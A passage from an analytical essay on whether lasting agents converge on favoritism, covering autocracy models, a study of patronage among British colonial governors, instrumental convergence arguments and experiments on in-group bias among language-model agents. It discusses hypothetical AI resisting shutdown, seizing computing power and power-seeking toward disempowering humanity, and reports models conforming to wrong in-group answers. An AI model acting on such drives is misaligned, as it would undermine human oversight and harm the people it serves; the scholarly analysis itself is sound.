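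The trade-off between loyalty and competence weakens when competent people have no good alternative to serving the ruler. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* makes this argument about armies. Dictators worry less that a competent army will stage a coup than that it won't defend them against a rebellion, since it can expect to survive a change of regime. If the rebels threaten the whole elite, a competent army has as much to lose as the ruler, so it stays loyal.

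Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, in *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, model a different danger, that the subordinate will seize power for himself. The ruler has to share enough of her income with him to make a coup unattractive. An incompetent ruler may do best with no deputy, and Gehlbach gives the example of Idi Amin, who often served as his own defense minister. Most rulers who choose a deputy pick someone of intermediate ability, as Gehlbach says Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. But a very capable ruler is more likely to defeat a coup, so she can risk choosing a very capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. An agent's own ability can therefore reduce its need for mediocre followers, at least when the danger comes from its subordinates.

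### The colonial governors

These models predict that favoritism makes government worse, but not by how much. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2018) measures the harm in the British Empire, where the Colonial Office in London sent governors to rule distant territories. Until 1930, its minister, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, appointed governors at his own discretion. That year, the Warren Fisher reform put these appointments under the supervision of an independent civil service board.

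Xu assembled records of all 456 governors of 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966. He counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestry, both held hereditary titles, had both gone to Eton, or had both studied at Oxford or Cambridge. In the 2017 version of the study, shared ancestry could mean a link of up to 16 steps in the family tree. Two men that far apart might never have met, so these ties show only that they were more likely to move in the same circles.

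Men from Eton might have differed from the rest in ability, so Xu tracked each governor under successive ministers in London, much as Bandiera and colleagues had tracked each fruit picker under different managers. Ministers stayed for about three years on average, and about a fifth of the governors gained or lost a connection during their careers.

Before 1930, a governor earned about 10 percent more when he was connected to the minister than when he was not. Each post had a fixed salary, so the increase came from postings to better-paid colonies, which were also larger and closer to London. Xu tested whether favored governors repaid the minister by working harder, comparing the revenue that the same governor raised in the same colony under different ministers. Revenue was about 4 percent lower when the governor was connected, largely because he granted more exemptions from customs duties,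 and investment fell as well. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, many of these exemptions went to the settler elite. Xu's explanation is that a connected governor had less reason to perform well because his next promotion depended less on his results.

The minister also lost by choosing the wrong people. According to the 2017 version, abler governors were more likely to be posted to the larger colonies after patronage ended, which suggests that connections had kept some of them out of those posts.

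After 1930, the gaps in both pay and performance disappeared. The Depression alone can't explain this, because it affected connected and unconnected governors alike. Aristocratic and school ties may have been losing influence in British public life anyway, so the reform may not explain the whole change. Still, this is good evidence that a rule about appointments can end favoritism without removing the social ties behind it.

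The damage may have outlasted the empire. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu 2019) found that countries that had more patronage governors are less able to raise taxes today. In the 2017 estimates, each extra year under a connected governor before 1930 lowered tax revenue in 2010 by 0.7 percent of national income, while extra years after the reform had no such effect. At that rate, a six-year term would lower tax revenue by more than 4 percent of national income, a surprisingly large effect after eighty years. The comparison covers at most a few dozen countries, so I put more weight on the results for individual governors.

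We learn more from the study about the harm favoritism did than about why the minister practised it. In Xu's model, the minister simply prefers to see connected governors do well. He didn't depend on a governor in Ceylon or Jamaica to keep him in office, so he could give up the power to appoint friends without risking his own position. A ruler whose position depends on her clients would have good reason to block such a reform, or to fill the board with her own people.

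### What favoritism costs a patron who wants to last

The longer a ruler plans to stay in power, the more she needs accurate information, because even a small risk adds up over time. Suppose the ruler in the adviser example faces the same odds in each of 50 periods. With able advisers, some of whom would betray her, she has about a 5 percent chance of surviving that long. With mediocre advisers her chance is 13 percent, so favoring them is sensible if these are her only choices. But if she could trust the able advisers, her chance would be about 60 percent.

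A patient ruler would therefore give up a great deal for advisers who are both able and honest. She could pay them more than her opponents offer, or let an independent board choose them. Higher pay is expensive, and officials chosen by a board would owe her nothing personally, a serious drawback when a challenger appears. She would also have to rely on her current advisers to judge when the change was safe. They misread the danger one time in five, and they would lose their posts if she brought in abler people.

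## Whether favoritism is useful for almost any goal

The rulers and patrons in the models discussed so far care about their own income or survival. The fourth premise of the argument for convergence extends the result to agents with almost any final goal. It relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which researchers developed to predict what advanced artificial intelligence would do.

### What the thesis covers

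In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It plays better with more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire some, if necessary by breaking into other machines. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) groups the drives into self-protection, acquiring resources, efficiency and self-improvement.

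The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He names five intermediate goals that would serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Neither list includes allies. Omohundro comes closest when he names trade, along with manipulation, theft, domination and murder, as a way to get what others have. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI systems that learn to form coalitions with one another because this helped them in training, though he calls the scenario "implausibly specific". Allies would still be a reasonable addition, since a helper is a kind of resource to any agent that can't do everything itself. They matter most to an agent with rivals, and Bostrom concedes that powerful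 rivals complicate his examples in ways nobody fully understands.

Favoritism is harder to add, because one of the efficiency drives works against it. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, an agent divides its resources so that an extra unit would contribute equally to its goal wherever it was used. He applies this to the parts of a single agent, but the same arithmetic applies to its partners. If another ton of steel would do more for the agent's goal with an outsider than with an old client, the agent gains by sending it to the outsider. It has a reason to give the steel to the client instead only if the client contributes something besides output, such as support.

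### Having allies, rewarding them and favoring them

The fourth premise conflates three claims: that it is useful to have allies, to reward them, and to reward them at the expense of better outsiders. A harbor master's goodwill, for example, would help both a charity that imports medicine and a dealer who imports cars, since their ships would unload sooner.

Whether an agent gains by rewarding someone who helps it depends on what that person would do without the reward. A volunteer may help a charity because he believes in its work, and a dockworker may unload every ship in turn because the law requires it. Kuipers (2022) points out in *Trust and Cooperation* that cooperation often leaves people open to exploitation by their partners, so voluntary cooperation requires trust. A reward can make a partner trustworthy, but so can a shared goal or a court that enforces agreements.

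Now suppose the harbor master wants both importers to hire his brother's trucking firm, although another firm is faster. Hiring the brother makes sense only if they have no easier way to win the harbor master over and his goodwill helps them more than the delay hurts them. Cars can wait a week, but some medicines would spoil. His goodwill is useful to both importers whatever their goals, but whether hiring his brother is useful depends on those goals.

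In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws a related distinction between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, even if almost every agent would benefit from loyal supporters, it doesn't follow that an agent should offer rewards for loyalty, or that those rewards should be jobs that others would do better.

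### Counting goals

Tarsney (2025) formalizes the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents an agent's final goals by the value it gives to each possible outcome, and draws these values at random because we don't know them. The draw has no bias toward any outcome, excludes no pattern of values and practically never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. An intermediate goal is weakly convergent if an agent with values drawn this way is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to.

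Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, choosing it is strictly convergent, because the agent can still do whatever it could have done in the other position and may prefer one of the additions. This supports the claim that allies are useful, because an agent with an ally who requires nothing in return can still achieve whatever it could achieve alone by not calling on him.

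Giving a post to an ally over a better candidate is different, because it makes some results more likely and others less so. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power, covering trade-offs like this one, can predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions. With four possible outcomes, it works as follows:

| What the agent can do | Value if one outcome is worthless and the rest are worth 1 | Value if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worthless |
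|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | 1 | 0.33 |
| Raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each | 0.83 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A ruler faces a similar choice between loyal but mediocre people and able strangers, if loyalty mainly protects her from being overthrown and ability mainly helps her achieve something ambitious. Whether she practises favoritism then depends on what she wants, contrary to the fourth premise.

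Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for making predictions about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power tempting and might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. Those sacrifices could include favors to allies. But an agent that had absolute power could get what it wanted without anyone's consent, so it would no longer need to win support with favors. He expects convergence to have relatively little predictive value in a world of many competing powers, where agents do need support.

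His framework also leaves out much of what makes patronage useful. His decision trees fix the probability of each chance event, so an extra option never makes the agent worse off. But people respond to what an agent could do to them. Myerson's ruler could recruit a stronger force when her captains could punish her for cheating, because she had effectively lost the option of cheating them.

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and finds even less convergence. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it has an even chance of hiring the client over the better outsider. When it has three or more options, it is slightly biased toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose a known client has a 90 percent chance of producing one result and a 10 percent chance of producing another, while each of two strangers has two equally likely results.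 If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it will choose the client about 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three were equally predictable. The client's advantage is small and, because it comes from being predictable, may be deserved.

The even odds depend on Gallow drawing the value of each possible world independently. An agent that loves a good harvest brought in by its client may then hate the same harvest brought in by a stranger. This assumption is doubtful because real agents usually value similar results similarly. An agent that cares only about the harvest will hire the better farmer unless it needs the client's support. Whether "most goals" call for favoritism therefore depends heavily on how one counts goals, and we can learn little about any particular agent from the count.

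### From useful to likely

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates claims that arguments about dangerous AI often merge. One is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

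Favoritism has the same levels. It may be useful to many agents even if few practise it, and many may practise it occasionally without making it their normal way of governing. Fukuyama's repatrimonialization is a claim about favoritism as the normal way of governing, since one official hiring a cousin does not make an institution patrimonial.

Thorstad examines two arguments for the strong claim about power. The first is that people will deploy AI agents with undesirable goals, and that these agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He replies that an agent can have undesirable goals without being dangerous, for example if it values green tea a little too highly. The argument works only if the agents care far too little about disempowering people, and he thinks the known failures of training don't show that such agents are likely. In one, a simple game-playing agent that should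 have opened chests learned to collect keys instead. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from its behavior in a long task.

The second argument rests on a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, if one choice leads to more possible states than another, at least as many ways of reassigning the agent's rewards among the states favor the first choice as favor the second. Being shut down leads to only one state, so by this count most reward functions favor avoiding it. Thorstad objects that one could reverse the result by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. He also objects that such counts are little evidence of how an agent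 will behave. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but he isn't likely to do any of these just because they outnumber the good option.

The same mistake is easy to make about favoritism. Shuffling the values an agent gives to ten applicants for a post would put the best candidate first only one time in ten. But agents don't acquire their goals by shuffling, so this doesn't mean that the agent has a 90 percent chance of choosing badly. A defender of the fourth premise has to show either that an agent learned its goals where favoritism brought an advantage, as in Whitaker and colleagues' simulation, or that favoritism serves the agent's goals in its current situation.

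Thorstad shows that the leading arguments fall short, but does not show that powerful AI agents will be harmless. Tarsney does not claim that these agents' goals will resemble random ones. Their positions are largely compatible, and neither supports the claim that favoritism is useful in all circumstances.

### When favoring allies pays

The economic models are more informative here because they specify the agent's circumstances. Four conditions make favoritism more likely to pay:

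- **The agent depends on others.** They must be able to refuse it something that it needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.
- **It cannot verify their service.** If it could tell at once whether a partner was honest or an adviser truthful, it would have less reason to prefer those whose loyalty it has already secured.
- **It can withhold the reward.** A supporter who would get the benefit anyway has no reason to stay loyal.
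- **Nobody outside enforces agreements.** A stranger whom a court would punish for stealing is as safe to hire as an old partner.

Not all of these conditions are necessary. In Bramoullé and Goyal's model, everyone knows who the expert is and nobody can steal, but groups still trade favors because outsiders bear most of the loss. The conditions together are also not sufficient, since an agent's most useful supporters may also be the best people for its jobs.

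None of the four mentions a final goal, which seems to support the fourth premise. But how much the agent gains by keeping its position depends on its goal. Let k be how much a favor sets back the agent's goal, Δp how much the favor raises the agent's chance of keeping its position, and V how much keeping the position advances the goal. The favor is worthwhile when Δp × V > k.

A ruler who wants palaces for herself loses them all when she falls, so V is large. If she wants the poor to have enough to eat, she loses only the difference between what she and her successor would do for them. If the successor would do just as well, V is zero and she has no reason to grant any favor that sets back her goal. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for goals that only the agent can be trusted to pursue.

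### Cheaper ways to get support

Even an agent that meets all four conditions does not value favoritism for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence*, a page on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who mistakenly infers that airline passengers must enjoy buying tickets, since nobody can fly without one. Passengers would stop buying tickets if they could fly without them, and an agent that favors clients only to get their support would stop if it found an easier way to get support.

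| Substitute | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | They please many supporters at once | Each supporter gets too little if the agent needs only a few, and deserters keep the benefit |
| Enforceable contracts | Strangers become as safe to deal with as insiders | Someone must be able to check the service and punish the agent as well as its partners |
| Impersonal rules | Anyone who does the work can expect the reward | The agent may change the rules, and existing clients will resist losing their advantage |
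| A reputation for fairness | Able outsiders come forward because they expect fair treatment | Outsiders can't punish favors that they never discover |

Omohundro recommends laws and enforcement for AI systems, along with cooperative goals. Some agents might not need a court, since Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) credits Carl Shulman with the related idea that an agent could make itself value retribution and reveal this to deter attackers. If a stranger could prove in this way that he would never steal, Board's patron could hire him without paying a rent. But she could also admit only partners who had made loyalty to her a final goal, which would create a new kind of closed circle.

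A reputation for fairness is worth more to a patient agent. Suppose a hidden favor gains an agent 5, but if outsiders find out, they stop dealing with the agent and it loses 1 in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.9, those losses add up to 9, so the agent stays fair only if its chance of being caught is above 56 percent. At 0.99, they add up to 99, and a 6 percent chance is enough to deter it. But an agent that is fair only to protect its reputation will stop when it is confident that nobody can see. Bostrom warns against relying on this kind of good behavior, since an agent that cooperates only because it benefits from doing so may turn on its partners when circumstances change.

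### Two agents in the same post

Suppose two agents run identical relief programs, each awarding ten contracts a year. The best bidder for each contract delivers 100 tons of food, so an agent that always chooses the best bidder delivers 1,000 tons a year. Each year, a council has an 80 percent chance of renewing the agent's mandate, so the agent stays for five years on average. If the agent gives four of the ten contracts to firms with friends on the council, which deliver only 90 tons per contract, the chance of renewal rises to 95 percent and the average stay to 20 years. If the agent is replaced, a less able successor delivers 800 tons a year. For simplicity, both agents care as much about later years as about this one.

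The first agent wants to deliver as much food as possible. Without favors, it would deliver 200 tons a year more than its successor for five years, or 1,000 extra tons. Granting favors reduces the gain to 160 tons a year but extends it to 20 years, for 3,200 extra tons, so the agent grants them. If the successor would deliver 950 tons a year, the agent would refuse, because favors would reduce the extra food from 250 tons to 200.

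The second agent also values food, but its final goal includes treating bidders impartially. Suppose that, by its own values, each contract it awards as a favor is as bad as losing w tons of food. With four favors a year, its total is 20 × (160 − 4w), which exceeds 1,000 as long as w is less than 27.5. If w is 20, it still grants the favors and makes 80 unfair awards over 20 years. It counts these as equivalent to losing 1,600 tons, in addition to the 800 tons of food actually lost. If w is 30, it awards every contract on merit and expects to lose its post 15 years sooner. The people it feeds then receive 2,200 tons less than if it had granted the favors.

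An agent whose final goal includes impartiality needs a larger gain before it will practise favoritism, but it may still do so. If the successor would deliver no food at, all, even the agent with a w of 30 would grant the favors, since they would raise its total from 5,000 to 16,800. An agent would refuse only if its w were above 177.5, which means counting one unfair award as worse than losing a delivery of 100 tons, and its refusal would reduce the food delivered by 14,200 tons.

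It also matters whose impartiality the agent cares about. Suppose it wants bidders to get fair treatment from whoever runs the program, and its successor would award all ten contracts each year as favors. If the agent refuses to grant any favors, bidders can expect five fair years followed by 15 years with ten unfair awards each, or 150 in total. If it grants four a year, they can expect only 80 over the same 20 years. The more this agent cares about impartiality, the stronger its reason to practise favoritism. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the agent care about its own conduct, and not just about the total amount of favoritism.

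A good enough substitute could lead both agents to stop granting favors. If open bidding under an independent auditor used up 30 tons a year and raised the chance of renewal to 95 percent, it would be worth 3,400 tons, more than the 3,200 from granting favors. If it used up 50 tons and raised the chance only to 90 percent, it would be worth 1,500. The agent that cares only about food would then keep granting favors, while an impartial agent with a w of 25 would choose the auditor, because it values the favors at only 1,200.

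If we don't know an agent's goals, we have no reason to expect such scruples. Tarsney says that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, and the same is true of favoritism. Someone would have to make the agent impartial, and the agent would then have to stay impartial. Bostrom and Gallow both find that agents tend to preserve their final goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. Bostrom also allows that an agent may change its goals to satisfy others' preferences about them. An agent that valued both food and fairness might agree to care less about fairness if the council would not renew it otherwise, for the same reason that it would grant the four favors.

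## Whether AI agents favor their own group

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to continue text. It has no body or relatives. When developers let it use tools or exchange messages with other models, it becomes an agent that can hand out points, cast votes and decide whom to believe. Researchers can therefore observe whether it practises favoritism instead of inferring it from assumptions about the agent's goals.

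If an AI agent does favor its own group, it may have copied the bias from people, who write a great deal about "us" and "them". Or the bias may be strategic, meaning that the agent favors insiders because it expects their support in return. A strategic bias should grow when the agent needs support and vanish when the favored party can't reciprocate, while a copied bias should appear whether or not the agent benefits. Only a strategic bias would be good evidence that long-lived agents converge on favoritism. A copied one would show that human favoritism can spread to machines through text, and developers might be able to train it away.

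### A taste for machine-written text

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to continue text, favored the in-group and disparaged the out-group. Only some of the models further trained to follow instructions or suit people's preferences did the same. This pattern is consistent with the models copying their training text. A base model completing a sentence has no allies to reward, and the "we" need not refer to AI models.

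*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer the work of other models. Models chose between comparable items, one with a pitch written by a model and the other with a pitch written by a person. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), used texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about products and research papers. On average, the models chose the item with the model-written pitch more often than human judges did. The human judges are an important control, because if the model-written pitches were simply better, people should have liked them just as much.

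This bias could harm people who write their own pitches, but it is a preference for a style of prose and doesn't depend on any tie between the chooser and the writer. A person who let a model rewrite his pitch would get the same advantage. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed this study's data, comparing the models that wrote the texts with the models that chose between them. It found no detectable extra preference for a model's own texts, so the models don't seem to be favoring themselves.

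### Dividing points between two students

In a 1970 experiment, the psychologist Henri Tajfel found that people favor members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Wang, Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) with 64 agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a student in one of two groups and divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 split the points about equally, and lower-numbered columns were better for the first student. When the two students came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

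The table shows the average column that the agents chose. The table's last column gives the average when the researchers had told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

| What the outsider loses for each point the insider gains | Two insiders | Insider and outsider, all agents | Insider and human outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
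| Half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favored insiders over other agents, and did so most when the outsider lost least. In that version, their average choice was close to column 3, which gave the insider 11 points and took 10 from the outsider. One agent chose column 1, which gave the insider 19 points and took 14 from the outsider, and said it wanted to support its own group member. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two rows, the agents still favored the insider, so they were not just drawn to low column numbers.

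The recipients didn't know who had given them points, so they couldn't return the favor. The agents knew that their own results depended on how others treated them, but their choices couldn't affect that treatment. A strategic agent would have had no reason to favor anyone, so these results support the copying explanation.

The bias disappeared when the outsiders were human, although human recipients couldn't repay the agents either. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm of treating people well, which overrode the model's tendency to favor its own group. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only one small model, and the agents gave up nothing of their own when they favored someone.

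### Whose answers agents believe

A ruler who listens only to insiders may miss a warning from an outsider. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents also favor advice from their own group. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B personas, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and had them answer multiple-choice questions. Two peers, one with a persona similar to the agent's and one with a different persona, then each recommended a different wrong answer.

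Lei and colleagues looked only at questions that the agent had answered correctly alone. They measured bias as the share of cases in which the agent switched to the more similar peer's answer, minus the share in which it switched to the less similar peer's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, GPT-4o's bias was 4 percentage points when the two peers differed only slightly in similarity to the agent, and 21 points when they differed most. Over the same range, DeepSeek-V3's bias rose from 1 to 20 points and Qwen3-8B's from 0 to 36.

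The bias nearly disappeared when the researchers hid the peers' personas. When only one peer answered, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38 percent of the time and a dissimilar peer's 31 percent of the time. Agents also made poor use of correct advice from dissimilar peers. When the two peers differed most, GPT-4o answered 87 percent of the questions correctly if only the similar peer was right, 58 percent if only the dissimilar peer was right, and 53 percent if both were wrong.

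The agent may also have inferred its peers' abilities from these personas. In one sample prompt, the software engineer hears from a data scientist who values analysis and an artist who values intuition. An agent that trusts the data scientist on a logic problem may be practising statistical discrimination, which the stranger test separates from favoritism. The bias was stronger in subjects that were difficult for GPT-4o, where anyone would rely more on a source that seemed competent. The researchers had also asked the models to play human characters, so the models may have been portraying how such people behave.

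Arbitrary labels avoid the problem of competence. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on nine tasks with a single correct answer. Seven peers unanimously gave the same wrong answer. When nobody had a label, the models adopted this answer in 13.3 percent of trials. Labels changed that figure as follows:

| Labels | Wrong answer came from the model's own group | Wrong answer came from the other group |
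|---|---|---|
| Blue group or green group | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The rise for the model's own family and the fall for human peers were not statistically significant. The models' trust in insiders was also much weaker than people's. In the 1990 human experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, conformity rose from 32 to 58 percent when the majority belonged to the participant's own group, and fell to 8 percent when it belonged to another.

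Distrust of the green group made the models more accurate, since the majority was always wrong. The trials could not show how much the same distrust would reduce accuracy if the outsiders were right, but one variation suggests that it could do harm. When the majority came from the model's own group and a single outsider gave the correct answer, conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4 percent. The outsider's correct answer seems to have pushed the models toward their own group.

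Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then conformed in 6.7 percent of trials without labels, 8.1 percent with a majority from their own group and 5.6 percent with a majority of outsiders. Neither difference from the unlabeled trials was significant on average, although the blue and green labels still had a small effect. This result is consistent with favoritism being a habit that reasoning can correct. But it is not evidence against strategic favoritism, because the models had nothing to gain by agreeing with insiders, so a strategic agent that thought about it would also have stopped favoring them.

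### False labels in a team

An agent might favor models from the same developer because they share a family name or because they write in similar ways. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated these two possibilities by telling agents the wrong family names. They formed teams of 9 to 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families, including Gemma and Qwen, and had them play two games. In Leader Election, at least three-quarters of the agents had to vote for the same candidate. In Exclusion, they had to agree repeatedly on whom to remove until only a few remained. Each team succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained anything by siding with its own family.

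The researchers divided each team into clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes. They measured how well these clusters matched the model families, on a scale where 0 means a match no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the range of averages across team sizes and compositions.

| What the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
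| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False names, clusters compared with those names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False names, clusters compared with true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents sided with others that had the same name, even when the name was false. Their real family had little influence. The remaining overlap between sides and real families was largest in teams of nine with families of unequal size, where giving every agent a false name meant that all members of one family got the same one. Color names also divided the teams. The models predicted text from their own family slightly better, but this difference was far too small to explain the clusters, so the agents weren't recognizing their kin by writing style.

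In the two games, teams that saw family names needed on average 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. In a third task, teams elected a leader whose answer to a science question counted for everyone, and showing the names reduced the share of correct answers by about a tenth.

This probably does not count as favoritism, since no agent received a benefit. The names may instead have given the agents a way to coordinate. A team that has to remove someone, and has no reason to prefer one victim to another, might easily begin with everyone called "Gemma". Whatever the reason, dividing by name made the agents worse at their only goal.

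### When a favor costs the giver something

Wang and colleagues' agents gave up nothing when they awarded points, but a patron usually has to give something up to gain loyalty. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the bias survives when giving points away leaves the giver with fewer. It covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic. In the main experiments, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions dividing ten points between an insider and an outsider. In one version it had to give all ten away, and in the other it could keep some.

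Without any history, the label alone had a large effect when giving took nothing from the giver. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the insider 9.6 points more than the outsider, but only 2.3 more when it could keep points for itself. For the twelve models with a clear bias in the first version, the median difference fell from about 6 points to about 2. Much of the bias that earlier experiments found may therefore appear only when agents give up nothing by favoring their own group.

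History had the opposite pattern. When giving left the agent with less, having played the ten rounds raised favoritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The bias extended to strangers with the same group label who had never given the agent anything. Direct repayment can't explain that, so Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones to find out what the agents had learned from it. The table shows how many more points four of the models then gave to the insider than to the outsider. Negative numbers mean they favored the outsider.

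| Model | Each group favored its own members | Everyone split evenly | The agent's group favored the other group | Groups favored their own, but this insider had been stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

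All the models favored outsiders if their own group had done so. They followed what they had seen others do and had no fixed loyalty to their own side. The last column shows that most models also considered how individuals had behaved. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider, while the four smallest still favored the insider.

When the history was real, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 split the points evenly from the first round, so they never saw favoritism to copy. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. But both models favored insiders by more than 5 points after a scripted history in which each group favored its own. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted this norm almost completely, but followed its group when the group favored outsiders. Impartial agents can apparently stay impartial among themselves, but many of them would learn favoritism from partners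 who practised it.

The agents' attachment to their group also depended on how it treated them. In one experiment, two members of an agent's own group exploited it while the others went along. Afterwards, agents on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models gave much less to members who had not directly exploited them, and agents on most models kept 8 or 9 of the ten points for themselves. In another experiment, agents could move to a richer group for free, but on 14 of the 15 models at most a tenth did. Those who stayed in the poorest group usually explained that its members had returned their support. However, when the richest other group invited them, 93 percent of the agents on GPT-4o and all of those on GPT-4o mini moved.

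Some of the numbers depend on how Chen phrased the task. When Chen worded it more plainly, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. For nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points in all four wordings Chen tried. The evidence also comes mostly from one developer's models.

### Copied or strategic

The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether favoritism disappears when nobody can return the favor. The agents still showed favoritism, which is evidence against the strategic explanation, at least for GPT-4o mini. In the study by Del Giudice and colleagues, agents took sides even though this worked against their common goal. But these studies had no comparison group in which agents would have benefited from favoring insiders, so we can't tell whether that would have made them do it more.

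Agents given Chen's scripted histories favored outsiders when their own group had done so. A model simply repeating what people write about groups would not do this, so the copying explanation needs refining. These agents copied the behavior they saw in the game, although they may have learned to conform from human writing. When they returned an outsider's generosity, they could have been following a human habit of gratitude or trying to secure more generosity later. Chen did not vary whether the recipient would have a chance to reciprocate, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

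Agents on most of the models kept fewer than three of their ten points after a history of play, compared with 3.4 to 8.7 without that history. An agent that aimed to gain points for itself and expected nothing back would have kept all ten. Either these agents had some other aim, such as behaving like everyone else, or they assumed that the game would continue.

None of these studies varied how much an agent needed support, so nobody has tested whether favoritism rises with need. Researchers assigned the labels or personas, and most games lasted between ten and thirty rounds. Chen mentions simulations of 500 turns by Messi Lee, in which trust within groups reinforced itself, but these did not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the agents' shared history. Above all, no agent could lose its position for lack of allies, unlike Myerson's ruler, who falls if her captains desert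 her.

An experiment could test whether an agent's favoritism is a copied bias or a strategy by making the agent's future depend on votes. Suppose an agent awards contracts, and the best bidder's work is worth 10 while a weaker bidder's is worth 8. The researchers would vary whether the weaker bidder shares the agent's label, whether he has a vote on keeping the agent in its post, and whether the agent needs that vote. An agent with a copied bias would favor him whenever he shared its label, regardless of votes, while a strategic agent would ignore the label and favor him only when it needed his vote. If the vote raised the agent's chance of staying by 30 percentage points and its later work was worth 20, hiring him would gain 6 in expected later work and lose 2 on the contract.

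Such an experiment should also compare agents that answer immediately with agents that reason first. Reasoning removed most of the bias that Soffer and colleagues found, but that bias brought the agents no advantage. If an agent could win a vote it needs by doing a favor, reasoning could lead it to practise more favoritism. Training could also increase favoritism, even without reasoning, if developers kept the agents that scored best in games where allies matter. Selection spread prejudice in a similar way among Whitaker and colleagues' simulated agents.

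## Whether a powerful guardian would need clients

The AI agents in those experiments kept their positions regardless of what their partners thought of them. A powerful enough guardian might be just as secure. The first premise of the argument for convergence is that a lasting agent needs support it cannot command, and the fifth is that a guardian is such an agent. A guardian whose position did not depend on anyone's consent would be an exception to both.

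### A ruler without challengers

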